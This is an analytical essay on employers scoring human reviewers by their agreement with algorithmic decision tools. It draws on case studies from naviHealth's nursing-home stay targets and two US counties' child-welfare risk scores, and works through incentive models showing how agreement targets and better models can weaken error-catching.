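# When Organizations Score Human Reviewers on Agreement With the Model They Oversee

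## What a human reviewer of a model does, and what can be counted

In human review of a model, a person sees the model's output on a case and can accept or change it before the decision takes effect. Insurers, hospitals, courts and online platforms use versions of this process. Some of these organizations also use agreement scoring, which means they evaluate, pay or discipline reviewers according to how often or how closely their decisions match the model's. This can conflict with the reviewer's job, which includes disagreeing when the model is wrong.

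Suppose an algorithm at a company that manages nursing-home stays for health insurers compares a patient with similar past patients and predicts discharge after 13.2 days. The patient's prescription for intravenous medicine runs 16 days beyond that. The company's case manager can press for more time or recommend that payment stop on the predicted date. A nursing-home association reported a patient like this to a US Senate investigation, according to Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT who investigated the company, naviHealth. Former case managers told them that a target for staying close to the predicted dates often meant choosing between their job performance and their conscience. The company said that the prediction is only a guide, and that Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan determine coverage.

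When the prediction suits the patient, the case manager can satisfy both demands. The demands conflict only when the case manager thinks the model is wrong, and those are the cases for which the company needs a case manager.

### The review step and its four results

A case arrives with its records, and the model produces an output, such as a date, a risk score, a label, or a yes or no. The reviewer looks at the case and the output and accepts the output or overrides it. An override is any decision that departs from the output. The decision then takes effect, sometimes after another person approves it. At naviHealth, for example, the case manager made a recommendation and a physician made the final decision.

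Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call an arrangement concurrent when the reviewer sees the case and the model's output together. In a sequential arrangement, the reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the model's, so the record shows what the person would have done alone. When a reviewer accepts the output in a concurrent arrangement, the record doesn't show whether they checked the case and agreed or just clicked through. Many workplaces have no independent first answer to examine.

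Either way, each reviewed case ends in one of four results:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output is correct | A: correct output accepted | B: correct output changed |
| Model's output is wrong | C: error accepted | D: error changed |

Four rates follow from the counts in the table:

- Agreement rate: (A + C) / (A + B + C + D), the share of all reviewed cases in which the decision matches the output.
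- Override rate: (B + D) / (A + B + C + D), which is one minus the agreement rate.
- Catch rate: D / (C + D), the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects.
- False override rate: B / (A + B), the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

The table fits yes-or-no decisions best, because overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one. A discharge date has many possible values, so a reviewer can override an error without correcting it. If a reviewer changes a stay from 13 days to 15 when the patient needs 29, the override should not count as a catch.

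A catch rate means little by itself, since a reviewer who overrides everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, to checking AI work. Its "hit rate", the share of errors corrected, corresponds to the catch rate, and its "false-alarm rate", the share of true statements changed, corresponds to the false override rate. According to the paper, a test "rewards suspicion" if it scores only the hits.

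The theory also separates a reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct outputs from their readiness to override. The usual measure of ability is d′ ("d-prime"), which equals z(catch rate) − z(false override rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs has a d′ of about 1.65. Another who catches 80% and wrongly changes 21% has about the same d′, so the two are equally able to spot errors, but the second overrides more readily. Pressure to agree with a model affects readiness to override, while ability depends on skill, time and information.

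Studies use these labels differently, so anyone comparing them has to check the definitions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the "hit rate" as the share of correct AI advice that people accept when it contradicts their own first decision. A high hit rate therefore means few false overrides, but it doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors people catch.

### Why two of the rates are easy to get

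Software can calculate the agreement rate and the override rate from the log alone by comparing two fields, so a manager can have each reviewer's rates the same day. The catch rate and the false override rate require an answer key, which is a set of decisions that someone treats as correct when calculating a reviewer's accuracy.

Counting how often a reviewer accepts a model's outputs is easy, but it can't replace measuring how often the final decisions are correct. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 7 cases out of 10 and a reviewer who accepts 7 of its outputs. Depending on which 7 the reviewer accepts, the final decisions can be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct.

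In the nursing-home cases, the right answer came late, if it came at all. Ross and Herman describe a woman with a broken leg whose insurer stopped paying in August 2020, a few days after the algorithm's predicted date. A judge ruled in late November that the insurer should pay in full. For another patient, the ruling took more than a year. Staff told the reporters that they did not always know what happened to patients after discharge. Appeals also mostly reveal stays that ended too soon, because few patients have any reason to contest one that ran too long. A case manager who wrongly extended a stay would therefore seldom learn of it from an appeal.

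Waiting for the outcome does not always show whether a recommendation was right. *The Problem of Evaluation* (1984) distinguishes two standards for judging MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics: what eventually turns out to be correct, and what a human expert judges correct given the same information as the program. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs that cover four likely bacteria, and the laboratory later isolates a rare fifth that no expert expected. MYCIN's builders doubted that this would make the program "wrong" in any useful sense. Patients also sometimes die despite the best available treatment or recover despite poor treatment. The builders therefore relied on experts, but their data showed that two specialists picked at random would disagree about 4 times in 10 on whether a given treatment was acceptable.

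An organization that wants an answer key sooner can make one by placing seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong output, in the queue and checking whether the reviewer catches them. It can also arrange blind review, in which someone decides the case without seeing the model's output. Both methods take money and staff time, while calculating the agreement rate takes almost none, which probably explains much of its appeal.

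### Who is graded against whom

MYCIN's builders graded the program by its agreement with doctors. They said openly that the program was "correct" if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. In two early studies, specialists approved its advice in about 75% of cases, which disappointed the builders, who had wanted 90%.

A third study changed their view of that number. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, took ten difficult meningitis cases and collected ten prescriptions for each. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had received, and the rest came from Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists wrote their own recommendations and then rated all the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable,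 compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result suggested that disagreement among the experts explained much of the low approval ratings.

Grading software by its agreement with clinicians remains common in cancer care. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of treatment-recommendation systems and found that the systems agreed with medical teams or guidelines at rates from 23.2% to 99%. Hasman recounts an early evaluation that took a different form, in which Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds compared human and computer-aided diagnosis on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain.

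In the MYCIN meningitis study, specialists graded the program's output. Agreement scoring reverses this by grading the reviewer against the model's output. The old weakness remains, because a reviewer who accepts an error scores as well as one who accepts a correct output. Agreement scoring also lacks two of the study's safeguards. The specialists formed their own view of each case before rating anything, while a reviewer usually decides with the model's answer on the screen. The study also gave human prescribers the same test as the program, which showed how much disagreement was normal, and an agreement score includes no such comparison.

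The same study also supports the opposite argument, that pressure to agree can improve decisions. In a blinded comparison, outside specialists approved 45% of the resident's prescriptions and 30% of the student's. Had either copied MYCIN, the approval rate would have risen to about 65%. Schoeffer and colleagues make the general point that if a model is right more than half the time and the reviewer cannot tell its errors from its correct outputs, overrides lower the expected accuracy of the final decisions. The specialists' ratings showed that copying MYCIN was a good policy, but nobody could have learned this from how often residents agreed with the program.

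### What the review is for

The damage agreement scoring does depends on why the organization wanted a reviewer. The legal article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine kinds of role a human can have, including correcting errors, slowing a process down and serving as a "warm body". Four purposes matter most here.

A human reviewer's most obvious job is to catch the model's errors. Agreement scoring penalizes justified and mistaken overrides alike, because the two look the same in the log. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who overrides a scan-reading tool and also reports the pattern of faults to others, who can restrict or retrain the tool. If agreement scoring leads reviewers to stop overriding, the people who maintain the model may also stop getting these reports.

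A reviewer may also have information that the model lacks. Wu and colleagues found that when cancer teams departed from the advice of Oncoguide, a decision-tree system built on clinical guidelines, the reasons included the patient's other illnesses, advanced age, features of the particular tumour and enrolment in a clinical trial. In one study they reviewed, the guidelines had no recommendation in 92% of the cases where the team and the system differed. Such a system may have applied its rules correctly to the facts it had. In these cases, the harm from agreement scoring falls predictably on unusual patients, and a high average accuracy does little to protect them.

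Human review also gives someone responsibility for a decision. That person has to give reasons for it, hear objections and be able to change the result. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that human review would keep this value even if AI became more reliable, because it helps "locate authority" and makes decisions revisable. If the model is very accurate, agreement scoring may let few extra errors through but still damage this function, because it penalizes the person who answers for the decision when they disagree with the model. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or organizations.

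Some organizations employ a reviewer because a rule requires one. If the rule requires only that a person be involved, scoring the reviewer on agreement does not affect compliance. Many rules require more. Washington State, for example, requires "meaningful human review" of government decisions that involve facial recognition. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds that under policies of this type, reviewers are expected to have the competence and authority to override. *Effective Human Oversight* (2025), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, summarizes one condition in a report on human oversight from the European Union's data protection supervisor as the ability to act "without fear of repercussions". Reviewers who are penalized for overriding the model do not meet that condition, even if they have the formal authority to override.

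### Automation bias and nominal oversight

Reviewers may follow a model too readily even when nobody scores them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. In a log, it looks the same as compliance with an agreement target, because both produce a high agreement rate and a low catch rate. Changing the performance rating may be enough for a reviewer who sees the error and accepts it to protect that rating, but a reviewer who never notices the contradictory evidence needs a different way of working.

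Nominal oversight is review that exists formally but would correct few or none of the model's errors. A low override rate does not show that oversight is nominal, because a careful reviewer of an excellent model will also rarely override it. Whether oversight is nominal depends on what the reviewer would do if the model made an error.

Other things besides agreement scoring can make oversight nominal. Gaube and colleagues list what a reviewer needs for review to work: access to the relevant information, the ability to notice and interpret it, the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. If any of these is missing, review can fail even if the employer never looks at agreement. They also point to productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of a model's outputs. Such targets favor agreement without measuring it, because accepting an output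 is usually faster than building a case for an override.

Ross and Herman report that when naviHealth employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for continued care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and that poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases. A senior manager told the reporters that the company was unaware of the complaint and trains its physicians to read every document in a case. If the supervisor was right, removing the case managers' target would not have been enough to fix the review, because the physician who made the final decision would still not have read the full files.

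## How agreement with the model enters a reviewer's evaluation

An employer can reward agreement with a model openly or almost unintentionally. The most explicit way is to set a numerical target for how closely a reviewer's decisions match the model's. Less explicitly, managers can track override rates and discuss them with staff without stating a limit. They can also leave the performance review unchanged but make overriding more work than accepting the model's decision, for example by asking for written reasons or a superior's approval only for overrides.

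Employers seldom publish how they evaluate reviewers, so the evidence comes from leaked documents, former employees and a few public agencies that have let researchers watch. Internal documents are good evidence of what managers asked for, but the evidence of what reviewers then did is mostly testimony.

### A numerical target at naviHealth

The best-documented target is naviHealth's, which is described in internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained. Much of naviHealth's work is for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the US public insurance program for people aged 65 and over. The government pays these plans a fixed amount per member, so a shorter stay leaves the plan with more money. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion and put it under its Optum division.

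A case manager using naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers menu questions, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and whether the patient can read and understand a newspaper. The software draws on a database of 6 million past patients and returns an estimate within minutes. It estimated 17 days for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes.

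That figure describes how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long this patient needs to stay or how long Medicare's rules would cover him. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that stays also depend on family support, the patient's home and the ability to pay. If past patients left early because they ran out of money, the forecast for new patients will be shorter as a result.

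In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The company worked out the figure for a case manager's patients as a group:

variance = (total days stayed − total days predicted) ÷ total days predicted

Suppose the algorithm forecasts 10 days for each of ten patients, or 100 days in total. To meet the 2023 target, the case manager must keep their combined stay to at most 101 days. If one patient needs 15 days, the other nine can stay a total of 86 days instead of the forecast 90. Under the 2022 target, they would have had 88.

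A realistic caseload leaves only slightly more room. One case manager told Ross and Herman about having 27 patients at a time, and 40 in one recent week. If each of 27 patients has a forecast of 17 days, the total is 459 days and the 1% allowance is 4.6 days. A patient who needs intravenous medicine for 16 days past the forecast, like the one in the nursing-home association's testimony, uses more than three times that allowance. Other patients would have to leave a combined 11.4 days early to offset the excess.

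The formula does not penalize stays that end early. When a case manager overrides the forecast to send a patient home sooner, the days saved can offset longer stays by other patients, whereas overriding it to keep a patient longer adds days to the total. The 2023 goal also counted "short stays", which happen when a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. A patient with a 17-day forecast who returns to hospital on day 5 takes 12 days off the total, so a medical setback can improve the case manager's figure. The 2022 document did not mention short stays. If the company excluded them that year, the change from 3% to 1% may have tightened the goal less than it appears.

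A case manager could also miss the target by bad luck. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, and each patient's true need differs from the forecast with a standard deviation of five days. For 27 independent patients, the standard deviation of the total is about 26 days, far more than the 4.6 days allowed. A case manager who gave every patient exactly the right stay would miss the target about 43% of the time. With 500 patients, the chance would still be about 22%.

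### What the former employees and the company say

The documents show that the target existed and that managers tracked it. A presentation to a larger group of employees compared case managers' results with the 1% target month by month. It also listed their average number of patients and how many they spoke to in person. The case managers in the presentation met the target early in 2023 but went above 1% in the summer.

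Accounts of what happened to people who missed the target come from former employees. Three former case managers, all licensed therapists, told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing it, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Supervisors asked what they could have done differently to get a patient out by the forecast date, and weren't satisfied to hear that the patient was still very ill. Other former employees had described similar pressure in 2021, before the years covered by the leaked targets. Managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly tried to extend care needed retraining.

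Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was the only one of the three to give her name. She said that supervisors held her to the 3% target and later the 1% target, and that naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed deadlines for filing documentation, which she blamed on her caseload, and the company had put her on a performance plan before firing her. Her dismissal therefore doesn't show that naviHealth would fire someone for missing the length-of-stay target alone.

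One of Lynch's own examples is a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who could not manage the stairs in his home when his forecast date came. A manager told Lynch to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down the steps while seated. The nursing home's director of rehabilitation thought this absurd and unsafe. But Lynch also said that Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay. If she was right about the rules, the forecast gave the correct coverage answer, and her objection was to the rules.

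Supervisors also watched appeals. A patient whose payment stops can appeal to an outside contractor, and the process usually adds several days to the stay. Lynch said a supervisor told her that too many of her cases were being appealed. In a 2023 meeting, another supervisor showed case managers that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to stays within a few months. Counting appeals against a case manager discourages the reporting of stays that ended too soon, which are the errors that matter to patients. The company said it asks patients why they appealed so it can learn about unresolved problems and improve its services.

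UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth uses a tool to deny care or gives employees an incentive to do so. It also said it does not base employee reviews solely on adherence to the projected length of stay. A naviHealth spokesperson called the 1% target one of several metrics and said it uses company-wide data. According to the spokesperson, if a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons, and nobody would apply the target to an individual patient's care.

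Both sides agree that closeness to the forecast was part of how the company assessed case managers. They disagree about how much it counted and whether it affected patients. The presentation also listed other measures, which fits the company's account of how much it counted. The company's position on patients is harder to accept, because a group total can only fall if some patients in the group leave sooner. Case managers couldn't deny payment themselves, but they decided which patients to press for.

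The target also had a reasonable purpose. Nursing homes had long earned more by keeping patients longer, and Medicare had paid for days some patients didn't need. Most people would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower, and a former naviHealth care coordinator supported the algorithm for that reason. Patrick Conway, who ran the Optum unit that oversaw naviHealth and had earlier been Medicare's top clinician, made the same argument. In 2022 he and colleagues reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. If case managers tended to extend stays out of sympathy, pressure to match the forecast could have corrected that tendency.

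But the company could save money by cutting either unnecessary days or necessary ones. To find out which it cut, someone would have to compare outcomes for similar patients who left on the forecast date and patients who stayed longer. NaviHealth could not point Ross and Herman to any peer-reviewed study that checked the predicted discharge dates against patients' outcomes.

### What the Senate investigation adds

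*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care, which covers nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, while its rate for nursing homes alone rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare was 2022.

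These figures count requests for permission to start a stay, while the case managers' target concerned how long a stay lasted once it had begun. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. The Senate staff cited Ross and Herman's reporting on the performance goals and added no documents of their own, so the report does not independently confirm the target.

The staff also found minutes from April 2021, when an internal UnitedHealthcare committee heard that a trial of another automated model had produced faster reviews and more denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original review had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month. If the explanation was correct, the model made the clinicians more accurate. But the denial rate would also have risen if the model had only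 made them stricter, so the increase alone doesn't show whether their decisions got better or worse.

Better evidence about naviHealth may come from *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. The trade outlet Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the judge has ordered the company to hand over performance evaluations and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors.

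### A watched override rate with no stated limit

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score in its child-abuse hotline since 2016. A screener takes a call, gathers records on the family and recommends whether the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool then gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will end up in foster care within two years, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory" investigation, but the supervisor can override it. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that this threshold flagged 29.3% of the children in referrals open to the workers' discretion during roughly the tool's first two years.

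For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at the county. Workers had attended, or heard about, monthly meetings at which an analytics team discussed how often workers overrode the mandatory investigations. They did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken limit.

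Some workers said they sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgment. One described cases in which the allegation was minor and the child seemed safe, but the family's history had pushed the score up. The worker would help a screener think the case through, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Other workers who felt no pressure themselves assumed their colleagues did. One screener guessed that supervisors who sided with the score over a screener's recommendation might be following the administration's wishes.

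An unstated limit on overrides may affect reviewers differently from a target like naviHealth's. A reviewer who knows how many overrides are allowed can save them for the cases that matter most, while one who has to guess may make far fewer than managers would have allowed. And if managers look at a monthly rate, a reviewer may find it harder to override the model after a month with many overrides, even though the earlier ones don't change the facts of the new case.

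The county still had good reasons to look at override rates. Unexplained differences between workers, or a sudden rise, can point to poor decisions or a fault in the tool, and workers in this county had earlier caught and overridden erroneous scores. If the analytics team checked whether workers had been right in the cases they overrode, the meetings could have improved both the tool and the decisions. But workers told Kawakami and colleagues that when they commented on a score, the replies tended to explain why the score was correct.

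Interviews with 13 people can establish that some workers felt this pressure and describe how it reached them, but they can't show how many decisions changed or whether the changes harmed anyone. Some of the workers knew of the meetings only by hearsay, and the researchers interviewed screeners and supervisors but not the analytics team. The researchers also removed the participant labels from the most sensitive quotations to protect people's identities, so it's hard to tell how many workers reported deciding against their own judgment. Comparing override records from before and after the meetings began would be a better test of the effect.

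The decision records that exist show that workers still often overrode the tool. Cheng and colleagues studied decisions from August 2016 to July 2018 and found that the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children was 9% with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20% if the county had followed the score alone. But the interviews took place later, when the tool had been in use for about five years, and by then workers believed they disagreed with it less than they once had.

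Cheng and colleagues also found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than the workers did, which gives managers an argument for pressing workers to agree with it. But the workers were mostly trying to judge whether a child was safe now, while the tool estimates what might happen over two years. A teenager who skips school may have a high score because of years of contact with public services, but a supervisor may still see no danger that calls for an investigation. In such a case, the override rate partly measures a disagreement about the purpose of the decision, which checking the score's accuracy would not settle.

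### More work for overriding than for accepting

Overriding a mandatory investigation in Allegheny County also took more work than accepting it, because only an override required the supervisor to write out reasons. The tool's designers wanted this to make people slow down and think. They also wanted workers to have a way to report scores that looked wrong.

Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that the step was tedious. They usually got no response to what they wrote, and some stopped sending comments. The researchers concluded that workers may sometimes have accepted a high score partly to avoid the extra writing. A supervisor faces this pressure even if no manager looks at override rates and the county throws the forms away.

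The requirement favored investigation because it applied when a supervisor wanted to close a case with a high score. When a supervisor went along with a wrong score, the burden fell on families, who faced an investigation they didn't need, and on caseworkers, who had to carry it out. One supervisor said caseworkers complained about cases the supervisor had sent them only because of pressure from above. The supervisor had trouble explaining these decisions because the caseworkers could not see the score. A screener estimated that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if everyone simply followed the tool.

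Asking for reasons only when someone overrides the model is still sensible in some ways. When most decisions match the model's, the organization is most likely to learn something from the overrides, and writing reasons for every decision would take a lot of time. The county could have kept the requirement but reduced its effect by answering the comments and also asking for reasons for a random sample of accepted scores.

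NaviHealth placed a similar burden on nursing homes that disagreed with a forecast. In a training document updated soon after the 2020 takeover, the company told case managers how to answer a nurse who thought a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to say that the forecast compared the patient with similar patients nationwide, adjusted for severity, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair, since a nurse who has information that the algorithm lacks should be able to say what it is. But the nurse had to explain why the patient was unusual, while the case manager could assume from the forecast alone that the patient was typical.

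An employer can also let reviewers act alone only when they agree with a tool. In November 2023, naviHealth loosened its rules on which nursing care requests its frontline clinicians could approve. For permanent nursing home residents, clinicians could now approve a request themselves if it met Medicare's criteria according to an algorithmic tool called InterQual. Otherwise, a clinician who wanted to approve the request presumably still had to send it to a physician. The change gave clinicians more freedom, since most such requests had previously gone straight to a physician regardless of the clinician's opinion, but it also made agreeing with the tool the quickest way to get a patient approved.

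Time pressure can have the same effect. The Senate staff found that UnitedHealthcare tested software that points reviewers to the important evidence in a file, and that the software saved six to ten minutes per request. The doctor or nurse still had to verify that evidence. If an employer then raises caseloads to match the time saved, anyone who reads beyond the highlighted passages will fall behind. The case manager with 27 patients, who used a different tool, said it was impossible to process everything correctly at that pace.

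### A risk score with no known target in Douglas County

Child-welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, who saw a risk score much like Allegheny's rarely moved their judgments toward it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026). The county randomly assigned some teams to see the score and others to work without it. A score below 9 meant a child had less than a 5% chance of removal from home within two years, while a score of 20 meant a 35% chance.

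The teams with access to the score used a version of the sequential arrangement. They read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case, made an initial assessment, and only then opened the score. Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a child with an allegation of sexual abuse already had an open case, and a score of 20 led the team to alert the colleagues handling it. We can't calculate a rate by dividing these two cases by all 207 reports, because only some of the reports went to teams that could see a score. A separate statistical test, however, found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions.

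Caseworkers took a score that matched their view as support and moved on. When it didn't match, they looked for reasons the tool might be wrong, such as that it relied on old records or left out the new allegation. One team closed a case despite a score of 19, reasoning that the tool couldn't account for details of how the parents were treating the child. Scores in the middle of the range seemed useless to caseworkers because they had to either investigate or close the case.

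There is only thin evidence that an absence of monitoring explains the difference from Allegheny. The county had told caseworkers that the score did not require any particular action. Eiermann and colleagues describe no target for overrides or regular tracking of them, but they don't rule out either one. A supervisor could review a team's decision, and one team worried that the supervisor would reverse theirs "because of the score". Caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, though they didn't know what the researchers wanted to find out.

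The two counties differed in other ways that could matter just as much. Douglas County's caseworkers decided in groups and formed a view before they saw the score. Their tool was new, and a high score did not trigger a mandatory investigation. The research methods also differed, since the Allegheny workers described their decisions in interviews, while the Douglas County researchers could read what people said as they decided. A fair test of monitoring would have to change only the monitoring, for example by introducing monthly override meetings for only some teams.

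Evidence from Douglas County also gives some support to people who think reviewers need a push toward the model. The caseworkers never questioned a score that agreed with them and nearly always found a reason to dismiss one that didn't. Some of their assumptions about the tool were wrong. For example, they expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use those records. Eiermann and colleagues did not track what happened to the children afterward, so the caseworkers may have been right to keep to their own judgment. But they had little basis for judging the score. Their training had lasted three hours and left out the technical details, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

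## What an agreement score rewards, worked out with numbers

Whether the Douglas County caseworkers were right to dismiss the scores depends on how often the scores were wrong and how well the caseworkers could spot the errors. For yes-or-no decisions, the model's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate d and the reviewer's false override rate f determine how much review adds to accuracy.

### Accuracy and agreement

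Without a reviewer, the share of correct decisions is 1 − e. The reviewer adds e·d by correcting some of the model's errors and takes away (1 − e)·f by changing some of its correct outputs:

accuracy gained by review = e·d − (1 − e)·f

The agreement rate falls with every override, right or wrong:

agreement rate = 1 − e·d − (1 − e)·f

False overrides lower both accuracy and agreement, while correcting errors raises accuracy but lowers agreement.

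A model that is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases produces 50 errors and 950 correct outputs. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2% corrects 30 of those errors and introduces 19 new ones. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96.1%, and the agreement rate is 95.1%. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy | Agreement rate |
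|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 100% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly changes 2% | 30 | 19 | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Never makes a mistake | 50 | 0 | 100% | 95.0% |
| Overrides 49 cases at random | about 2.5 | about 46.5 | 90.6% | 95.1% |

The reviewer who accepts everything gets a perfect score but corrects none of the model's errors, and the reviewer who never makes a mistake gets the lowest score of the four. An employer who knew the model's error rate could ask for 95% agreement instead of 100%, but the reviewer who overrides at random would also meet that target while making the decisions much worse.

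If the second reviewer learned to catch 80% of the errors, they would make 10 more corrections per 1,000 cases, and their agreement rate would drop by one percentage point. The score does reward avoiding false overrides, which matters because 95% of the outputs are correct. Cutting the false override rate from 2% to 1% would raise both accuracy and agreement by 0.95 points.

### Whether to override

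Suppose an employer pays a reviewer an amount a for each decision that matches the model's. It also audits a share q of cases against an answer key and pays w for each audited decision that is right. These payments can stand for anything the reviewer values, including a good rating or keeping the job. After looking at a case, the reviewer estimates a probability p that the model is wrong.

- Accepting brings a + qw(1 − p) on average.
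- Overriding brings qwp on average.

Overriding pays only if the second amount is larger, which rearranges to

p > 1/2 + a/(2qw)

With no agreement payment, the reviewer would override whenever they thought the model was more likely wrong than right. If they judge those chances well, this also gives the most accurate decisions. The agreement payment raises this threshold above 50%. With a = 1, w = 5 and audits of half the cases, the reviewer has to be more than 70% sure that the model is wrong. If the employer audits only a quarter of cases, the threshold is 90%. If it audits one case in ten, the formula gives 1.5. No probability can be that high, so the reviewer can always expect to earn more by accepting the model's output, even when they know it is wrong.

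With a threshold of 70%, the reviewer accepts outputs that they think are 65% likely to be wrong. If they are right about the odds, 100 such cases contain 65 errors. Accepting them all leaves 65 wrong decisions, and overriding them all would leave 35.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer cares about average pay but not risk, that audits find the right answer, and that auditors pick cases without regard to whether the reviewer overrode the model. It also leaves out conscience. If being right is worth v to the reviewer even when nobody audits the case, qw in the formula becomes qw + v. When auditors check one case in ten and v = 2, the threshold is 70%, the same as when they check half the cases and v = 0. An employer with conscientious staff may therefore see little harm from agreement scoring at first, and more as those people leave.

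### Whether to check

So far the reviewer has already formed a view of the case, but forming one takes work. Suppose that before checking, the reviewer knows only the model's overall error rate, and that checking costs c in time and effort and reveals the truth. A reviewer who doesn't check accepts the output, because the model is usually right, and earns a + qw(1 − e) on average. One who checks and acts on the result is always right, but earns the agreement payment only when the model is right too. That brings (1 − e)a + qw − c. Checking therefore pays only if

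e(qw − a) > c

The error rate multiplies the whole left side, so a better model weakens the incentive to check. Keep a = 1, w = 5 and q = 0.5, and let a check cost 0.05. At an error rate of 5%, the left side is 0.075, which is more than the cost of a check, so the reviewer checks. At 1%, it falls to 0.015 and the reviewer stops checking. To get them checking again, the employer would have to raise w from 5 to more than 12, or to more than 102 if the error rate were 0.1%. Dropping the agreement payment would help, but not enough by itself at an error rate of 1%.

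A better model makes fewer errors, so the employer needs less checking. If an uncorrected error costs the employer 100, a check is worth its cost to the employer until the error rate falls to 0.05%, but the reviewer stops checking at about 3.3%. Under these simple assumptions, reducing the model's error rate from 4% to 3% would make the final decisions worse, because the reviewer would go from catching every error to catching none.

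Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a worker who sees an AI system's output chooses how much effort to spend looking for errors, and the employer sees only whether the submitted answers are correct. The worker knows the system's error rate, e, and never spoils a correct output. If pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct answer and the worker doesn't mind risk, the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e. Cutting errors tenfold eventually means about ten times the pay. More elaborate bonus schedules don't remove the problem, as long as pay depends only on accuracy and never falls when more answers are correct. For these schedules, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on pay that grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/e, but still without limit. Their result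 also covers random spot checks.

Their result builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon at the Wharton business school. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company in this position may sensibly delay a better model, run it without human review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. It can also look for a model that fails in predictable places. Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of cases, but all its errors fall in a recognizable 5% of cases. The error rate in that group is 20%, so with the payments above, checking each one is worth 0.3 to the reviewer and costs 0.05.

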